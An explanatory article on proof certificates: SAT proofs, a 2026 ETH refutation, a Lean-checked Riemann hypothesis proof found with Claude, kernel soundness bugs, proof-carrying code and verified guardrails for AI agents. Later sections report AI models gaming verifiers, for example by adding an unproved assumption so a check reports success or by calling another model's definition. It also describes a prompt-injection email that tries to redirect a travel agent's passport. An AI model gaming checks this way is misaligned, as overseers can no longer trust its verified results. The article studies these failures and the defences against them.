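Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976. His proof assumes that no two pigeons share a hole, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the removed hole, it moves to the hole that the removed pigeon had occupied. This leaves one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, and still no sharing. Repeating the step eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption. Cook introduced new variables for the positions at each stage, which keep the length of the proof polynomial.

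DRAT allows such new variables, and Heule and colleagues note that it is as powerful as Cook's system, up to a polynomial difference in proof length. A short DRAT proof of the pigeonhole principle therefore exists, but a solver has to find the right variables to produce it. The Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem might also have a short proof that depends on finding the right variables. Heule and colleagues left open whether it has a proof that people could read or whether a gigantic division into cases is the best possible.

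Nobody has found unsatisfiable formulas that provably require very long DRAT proofs. According to Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), the question is still open even for weaker systems that can count modulo a prime number. Proving that every proof system needs very long proofs for some formulas would prove that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

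### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 gives a new upper limit on the length of certificates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms decide whether a formula with *n* variables and at most *k* literals per clause has a solution, for any fixed *k*, in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from factors that are polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which ETH had ruled out.

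*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. The clauses "*x* or *y*" and "*y* or *z*" share the variable *y*, and five assignments satisfy both. The method turns the clauses into polynomials and replaces *y* in the second clause with the mixture (1 − *T*)*y* + *Tz*, where *T* is a number we can choose. The count then becomes 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1, the second clause no longer contains *y*, so the clauses can be counted separately, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm uses this value and the line's slope, −2, to recover the value at *T* = 0, which is the true count of 5. For large formulas, the curve is more complicated, and most of the difficulty is in computing enough slopes efficiently.

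Both algorithms are deterministic. Szeider confirms this for OpenAI's, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states it for the other. An algorithm that makes random choices can miss a solution by chance, but a deterministic algorithm that counts zero solutions has proved that there are none, and a complete log of its run is a certificate that anyone can check step by step. So every unsatisfiable formula of this kind has a certificate of subexponential length. This also refutes a 2016 conjecture by Marco Carmosino and colleagues that, for large *k*, even the best certificates of unsatisfiability take almost 2ⁿ steps to check.

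The overseer would have to trust that the algorithm is correct, which both companies proved in Lean. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker but still subexponential bound. The page for Anthropic's paper describes the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

The lower bounds for resolution still hold because their proofs don't assume ETH. Many random formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs, so no one can translate the new algorithm's runs on them into resolution proofs of similar length. These bounds don't determine whether DRAT can express the algebra compactly.

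Polynomial certificates are still a long way off. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out that the new exponent is larger than $n^c$ for any fixed $c < 1$, once *n* is large enough. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990, says that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to such a power, and it remains plausible. The paper shows that many hardness results derived from ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. But the hypothesis limits algorithms that must find the answer themselves, and certificates could be shorter than any such algorithm's run.

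The improvement also doesn't carry over to every problem that people encode as a formula. Fortnow's example, on the blog Computational Complexity, is the travelling salesman problem. Translating it into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the new algorithm is no faster than the old methods, which take roughly 2ⁿ time for *n* cities. The improvement therefore doesn't shorten the certificate that a route is optimal.

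Both new algorithms also count solutions, so a subexponential-length log of a run can certify the exact number. Nobody knows a polynomial-length certificate for such counts, and Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) note in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* that one would imply NP = coNP. They use the new algorithms to speed up a different kind of check, in which a verifier asks the prover random questions. For formulas with few clauses per variable, the prover's running time becomes subexponential while the verifier's stays polynomial.

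None of this would have helped with the Pythagorean triples. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds, in a simplified model of the computation required, that algorithms of Anthropic's type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The Pythagorean formula had 3,745. Fortnow predicts on the blog Computational Complexity that the new method will never beat clause learning in practice, so certificates for real searches will probably keep coming from solvers like Heule's.

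## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. Within a day others had verified the proof by computer, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

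Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ when the complex number *s* has a real part above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other *s* except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and according to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays close to a standard estimate. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, the estimate would be off by less than about 1.1 million. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

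Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and 175,187 files with no comments. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it was over 250,000 pages long and he decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The note describes where the argument came from, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Sergei Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial with a zero of multiplicity *m* at every solution of the equation. A non-zero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so the equation has at most *d*/*m* solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity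 with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links. A specialist can learn from this sketch but can't use it to judge whether the proof is correct.

### Does the Lean statement match the hypothesis?

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any theorem that comes with Lean code. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the Lean statement? Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities (the developers and users of Lean and its shared mathematics library) answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared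 "full confidence" in the proof.

Buzzard illustrates a bad statement with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n: \quad \text{if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it without exploiting a bug, so people discover this kind of mistake when they attempt a proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. If it covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof of a case that Fermat settled in the seventeenth century.

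The Riemann proof avoided most of this risk because Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. In ordinary notation, it covers every complex number *s* and reads:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \ne 1 \text{ and } s \ne -2(n+1) \text{ for every natural number } n, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

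Because *n* starts at 0, the expression −2(*n* + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. A reader who assumed that *n* starts at 1 would think the definition had missed the zero at −2. The definition excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere.

Other AI-written Lean code needs more scrutiny. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

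When Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, just stating a theorem can take thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. He considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that it is right. The proof is good evidence that no mistake made the statement false, but it does little to rule out a mistake that made it too weak.

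### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

A Lean proof is not verified until it compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that Claude had written earlier in 2026, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

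Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann archive without error on the day of its release. He also found that its 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, which rules out a tampered definition. Dozens of other people compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof.

Lean code that compiles might still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. For example, a file could name a trivial claim "RiemannHypothesis" and prove that. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the intended statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independently written tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

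A proof can also depend on an assumption that someone added as an axiom. Sutherland had Lean list the axioms behind the archive's five main theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, they allow a proof to treat equivalent statements as equal, to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat related objects as equal after grouping them.

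An unusual axiom in the list would have been a warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean command that runs a calculation as compiled code and adds an axiom that the result is correct. Anyone who accepts a proof that uses this command must trust the whole compiler, and people have used known compiler bugs to prove contradictions with it. The Riemann proof doesn't use this command.

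J. L. Nielsen raised a different objection in a manuscript dated the day of the release, arguing that the proof was invalid because some properties defined inside it hold trivially. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection with a separate build of the archive and an audit of its dependencies. In general, a trivial definition inside a proof does not invalidate it. Suppose a proof defines "nice" so that every number is nice, and then shows that every nice number is smaller than its successor. The definition is pointless, but the result is true of every number. Only the definitions that appear in the final statement can change what the theorem means.

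### The false Collatz disproof

All these checks assume that the kernel rejects invalid proofs, but in July 2026 it accepted one. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in the programming language Rust.

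In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports two unrelated bugs. For a certain kind of nested definition, Lean's kernel dropped some parameters without checking them, so it could miss an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check such expressions, but a bug in the old version made it accept the invalid one in Kumar's proof. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of his report.

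Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug only a week earlier. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over the kernel's design. The consistency test for Nalimov's chess tables had a similar weakness.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems that OpenAI had found through AI testing, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two separate proofs of a contradiction.

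An attacker could exploit the Collatz bug only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, past the part of Lean that normally checks it first. Some of the code in the Riemann archive also skips those checks, as Maier points out, so the kernel was the only safeguard there. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws, but saw no sign that one had done so here. Several AI results had needed a retraction, but none of those had a Lean certificate.

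### Checkers with a proof of their own

Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, responded to these bugs by looking for a checker whose verdicts could be justified. He recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that his first version justified every step in set theory as it ran, which was too slow for practical use. He then supervised Claude as it wrote another checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that con-leche is sound. The soundness proof interprets each Lean statement as a set and each proof of the statement as an element of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one.

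*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what an overseer who relies on con-leche still has to trust. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and that proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turned con-leche into a runnable program could also have bugs, as could the code that handles very large numbers. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug could now make both checkers give a wrong result only if it existed in two separate compilers.

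By the evening of 20 November, Sutherland had these results for the Riemann proof:

| Checker | How it relates to Lean's kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Runs the official kernel on each module | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Independent, written in Rust | Accepted the whole exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel's design | Accepted all modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |
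| con-leche | Separate design with a soundness proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes on 64 threads |

Older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one of the types it uses. By 22 November con-ron had accepted it too. The joint certificate also lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier, that kernel was still checking the complete export on the morning of 22 November. The communities had strong evidence when they certified the proof, because the same kernel had accepted every module separately, but one of the slowest checks was still running.

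Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before the release, so outsiders had reason to want checks that the company did not control. Claude was involved in much of the verification. It had written con-leche as well as the proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also used Claude Code when he repeated the main checks (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A sceptic should therefore give extra weight to nanoda and Lean's official kernel, which other programmers wrote before the proof existed. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) repeats the verification on a different type of processor, which helps to rule out a hardware fault.

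### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The proof turned out to be far longer than necessary. Alpöge's note predicted that it "will be massively simplified, likely immediately", and five days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, published a much shorter version. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, and Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, give these line counts:

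| Version | Date of count | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 20 November | 17,374,215 |
| The release after trimming by the Lean community | 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Sernau's rewrite, readable edition | 25 November | 477,927 |
| Sernau's rewrite, compact edition | 25 November | 112,827, including about 76,000 lines of code |

Trimming removed about a fifth of the original, while rewriting removed more than 97%, so most of the length came from how Claude had first written the proof. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read the original and less than a month to read the code of the compact edition.

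The compact edition proves the same five statements as the original, so a checker can verify it without anyone having to trust Sernau or compare the two arguments. On 26 November Rubinstein reported that six kernels, including two versions of Lean's own, had accepted it, so the unfinished run on the original proof no longer mattered much.

It is unclear how much shorter the proof can get. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, noted that people had merged more than 2,000 further changes by 27 November, but the number of declarations the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. He thinks further progress will take a bigger step. The plateau had lasted only two days, so it is weak evidence of a lower limit.

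Even the compact edition is not an explanation. It relies on Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, and it does not show a reader which steps matter. Its size is still encouraging, because its 76,000 lines could well correspond to a book-length account. Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, took about half a million lines to formalise an argument that fits in a few hundred pages, though lines in different proof assistants are hard to compare.

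Rubinstein has begun such an account with help from several AI models. His working draft of 22 November has 265 pages and covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians gathered in a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

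### Does the certificate cover a written account?

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, and asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled could wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

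They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, which gives a weaker bound, and its proof uses a different calculation. Elsewhere, the Lean bound includes a quantity that the paper's bound does not.

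Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct despite these mismatches, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But other mathematicians may want to reuse a lemma from it, and the Lean check does not cover a lemma that differs from its Lean version. The written proof therefore needs the same review as any other.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because it would have to resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language. People can still compare a particular paper with its code. ChatGPT found the discrepancy in derivatives within four minutes when Bastounis and colleagues asked it about that lemma. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that tries to make Lean proofs follow the written argument. The system handles Euclid's geometry,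 but its conditions for a faithful translation are necessary but not sufficient.

Alpöge's release avoided the problem because it had no written proof, as Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The problem returns when someone writes a readable account, because the kernels certified the Lean code and their results would not reveal an error in Rubinstein's draft.

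### Is an unread proof worth having?

Several critics think that the Lean certificate gives mathematicians much less than a proof should. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) extends the kind of attack on formal verification that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made in 1979. It argues that a Lean proof does not give the certainty claimed for it, because anyone who trusts the proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system, and so on without end. Its main example is the Collatz disproof.

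This argument is right that some trust always remains, but it is less convincing as a reason to doubt the Riemann proof, because checkers written by different programmers in different languages, and run on different processors, would all have to fail on the same proof. The article also mistakenly lists part of the AI model among the things to trust, though a sound kernel rejects a bad proof no matter who or what wrote it.

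De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can understand and share them. In principle, a reader can check such a proof without taking anyone's word for it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, takes a milder position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not think he knows a result until he has studied the argument.

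Most people who accept the Riemann proof rely on the word of Sutherland, Rubinstein and other checkers. But anyone with access to a large enough computer can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes. Some traditional proofs are harder to check independently. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee read all of it.

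Thomas Hales, who led the Flyspeck project, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, a verified theorem is valuable even before anyone understands why it is true.

Fukui argues that kernels can now take over the part of refereeing that checks correctness. People must still decide what the formal statement should be and work out why the theorem holds. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, draws on his own experience of submitting a long paper, which claimed that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error that such papers nearly always contain, and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. When he tried, with AI agents doing most of the typing, he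 found a step that he had not proved in the manuscript.

Errors in a readable proof can also go unnoticed for a long time. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had already spent months on it. Some eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil wrote that readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

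The certificate is enough for anyone who only wants to use the theorem. If their result assumes the Riemann hypothesis, they can drop that assumption without understanding the proof. But a mathematician who wants to apply the method to a new problem needs to know why it works. Alpöge expects the method to also prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a wider class of functions. Until people understand the argument, they will depend on AI models like Claude to extend it, and will have to check each new result the same way.

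## Proof-carrying code: programs that arrive with a safety proof

Some programs have to run inside the core of an operating system to be fast enough, and a fault there can corrupt the whole machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which the operating system runs such a program only if it arrives with a formal proof that it is safe. (The "kernel" in the title is the operating system's core, not a proof assistant's kernel.) The proof only has to show that the program stays within limits that the operating system's designers have published, not that it does its job well.

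### From a policy to a proof

The method has four steps:

1. The designers publish a safety policy. It contains rules that turn any program into a logical condition, axioms that proofs may use, and a precondition, which states what the operating system guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The supplier applies the rules to the program and proves that the precondition implies the resulting condition.
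3. The operating system receives the program and the proof, and generates the condition again from the code it received.
4. A checker confirms that the proof establishes this condition. The program can then run without any safety checks along the way.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, short programs that look at each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. A filter gets the address *p* of the packet and its length *n* in bytes. The precondition includes

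$$n \ge 64 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{readable}(p + i) \text{ for every multiple } i \text{ of } 8 \text{ with } 0 \le i < n$$

where "readable" means that the program may load the eight bytes that start at that address. Suppose a program uses one part of the packet to choose which other part to read:

| Line | Instruction | Condition before this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the eight bytes at *p* + 8 into *x* | readable(*p* + 8) and readable(*p* + (*m* AND 56)), where *m* is the value stored at *p* + 8 |
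| 2 | Replace *x* with *x* AND 56 | readable(*p* + (*x* AND 56)) |
| 3 | Replace *x* with *p* + *x* | readable(*p* + *x*) |
| 4 | Load the eight bytes at *x* as the result | readable(*x*) |
| 5 | Stop | None |

The rules fill in the last column from the bottom up. A load adds the condition that its address is readable, and a calculation replaces the variable with the formula that the line computes. The supplier has to prove the condition in line 1.

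The first half holds because 8 is a multiple of 8 and less than 64. For the second half, 56 is 111000 in binary, so "AND 56" keeps three bits of *m* and sets the rest to zero. The result is a multiple of 8 from 0 to 56 whatever the packet contains, and every packet has at least 64 bytes. The program is therefore safe even though it never compares the position with the packet's length. If the programmer had typed 120 instead of 56, the program could read far beyond the end of a short packet, and no valid proof would exist.

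If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the checker rejects the program unless the proof still shows that the program is safe. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only who supplied the program. The overseer has to trust the policy, the software that generates the condition, the processor and the checker, which was about five pages of C. Nobody has to trust the supplier or the software that found the proof.

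### Four packet filters

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the machine-level language of the DEC Alpha processor. IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
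| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

The usual alternative was to interpret each filter and check every memory access as it happened, which took about ten times as long per packet. The proved filters also ran about 25% faster than filters with checks inserted into their code. For the TCP filter, the time saved exceeded the proof-checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. Traffic on a university network was measured at about 1,000 packets a second, so this took between one second and half a minute.

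These programs were easy to prove safe because none had a loop. To prove a loop safe, someone must supply an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee wrote one by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Necula and Lee warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program length, though none in their examples did.

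### Accepting an optimisation without its reason

The TCP filter finds the port number in a packet by shifting a 64-bit number right by 46 places, keeping four of its bits and adding 16. A reader would struggle to guess why. The four bits hold the length of the packet's header in units of four bytes, and shifting by 46 places instead of 48 multiplies this length by four without a separate instruction.

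The operating system can accept the filter without this explanation, because the proof only has to show that the program reads from permitted addresses. The calculation can give a position as high as 76, and a packet may have only 64 bytes, so a safe filter must check the packet's length before reading there. The proof requirement is the same whether a programmer worked out the instructions or a computer found them by trying millions of sequences.

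The overseer also doesn't have to ask whether a faster filter exists, which would require considering every possible program. But the proof doesn't show that the filter is useful. Necula and Lee's policy placed no requirement on the filter's result, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed. This is acceptable for an operating system, because a useless filter harms only the application that supplied it. It is less suitable for an overseer who also depends on the program doing its job.

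### AI models that write programs with proofs

Necula and Lee thought the difficulty of generating proofs automatically was one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. AI models can now do much of this work. Researchers usually test them in Lean or in languages such as Dafny and Verus, where the programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs and a verifier tries to prove it. *P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks by what the model has to write: the proof alone, the program and its proof, or the specification as well.

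Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, although the three sets of tasks differed.

Success rates in Lean have since risen quickly. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) took 159 existing Rust programs, wrote their specifications by hand and asked AI agents only for the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% of the programs and Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0%, including half of the larger ones. The proofs cover idealised versions of the programs, because the translation into Lean replaces rounded decimal numbers with exact ones and often ignores the size limits on whole numbers. A program with a valid proof could therefore still fail because of a rounding error or an overflow.

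More can go wrong when the model also writes the specification. In *VeriContest* (2026), which uses problems from programming competitions, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, correct specifications for 57.2% and valid proofs for 13.8%. It got all three right for only 6.8%.

People make mistakes in specifications too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with specifications that people wrote in Lean. In its original evaluation, no system solved more than one problem from start to finish. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer AI agents on it and concluded that 80 of the 161 specifications were wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On the problems where the specification and the other fixed parts were sound, the best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, so the benchmark had caused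 many of the failures that might have been blamed on the models.

### Verified programs that do the wrong thing

*VerusEval* (2026) describes two ways a proof can be worthless. If the precondition is never true, or the required result is always true, every program satisfies the specification. Other specifications are merely too weak. For example, a model's specification for finding the shortest list in a collection required the answer to have the right length, but not to come from the collection.

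The share of programs that pass a verifier can therefore mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal claim about their result. The method had expressed the requirements as test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true while it verifies the rest of the program. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a separately defined specification, though this figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because a program can also state a meaningful requirement directly.

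Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects programs that don't refer to the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed tests that the model had not seen. Because the proofs were valid, the most likely cause is specifications that didn't match the tasks, but faulty tests or errors in the verification software could explain some of the failures.

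A model given the program before it writes the specification may copy the program's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a task description and a faulty program. For the simplest programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 specifications that reproduced the fault and 12 that were too weak to exclude it. A verifier would accept the faulty program in either case. It is therefore safer to write the specification before anyone has seen the program, as the designers do in proof-carrying code.

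Models also find shortcuts. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model formalised the conditions for joining a clinical trial and a second was supposed to do the same independently, so that Dafny could test whether the two versions agreed. In one case, the second model called the first model's definition, and Dafny confirmed that the two were identical. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a task whose specification was impossible to satisfy. The model detected this and added an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported success. After training penalised such shortcuts, the model almost stopped using them.

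### Certificates for an agent's actions

Proof-carrying code certifies a whole program before it runs, but an AI agent chooses its actions one at a time and reacts to what happens. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that the agent attach a Lean proof to every action. In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent can't prove that this action complies with the contract, so the action doesn't run, even if nobody detects the attack or examines the agent's motives.

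The contract's authors supply a model of what each tool can do. Write $D(s, s')$ if the model allows the state $s'$ to occur during an action that starts in state $s$, and $C(s')$ if $s'$ satisfies the contract. The agent must prove

$$\text{some } s' \text{ satisfies } D(s, s'), \quad \text{and every } s' \text{ with } D(s, s') \text{ satisfies } C(s')$$

for every state $s$ that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see. Without the requirement that some $s'$ exists, an action for which the model allows no outcome would pass automatically, just as a stalemate would have counted as a win in Hurd's chess tables.

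So the agent can change its plans freely, and whoever writes the contract doesn't have to work out in advance which actions are safe. Ciliberto and colleagues proved their guarantees in Lean, but they did not test whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough to do useful work.

Systems that researchers have tested put more of the work on the overseer's side. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the agent describes its action in a fixed format and a solver checks it against human-written safety axioms. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for customer-service agents in Lean and proved once that the program applies them correctly. The program then allows or blocks each action without a proof from the agent.

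Sankar and colleagues ran five models on simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. The share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the guard told them which rule they had broken, but this difference could be due to chance.

In a second test, attackers tried to manipulate the agents. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The policy in this test let agents read records but not change them, so many ordinary tasks were impossible. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and agents still completed about 75% of them, while direct attacks there succeeded 2.4% of the time.

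*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before the agent acts. In one example, the agent plans to cancel a flight reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects the plan because the airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already taken one of the flights. The agent can then correct the plan before changing anything. Since the agent may later depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each action.

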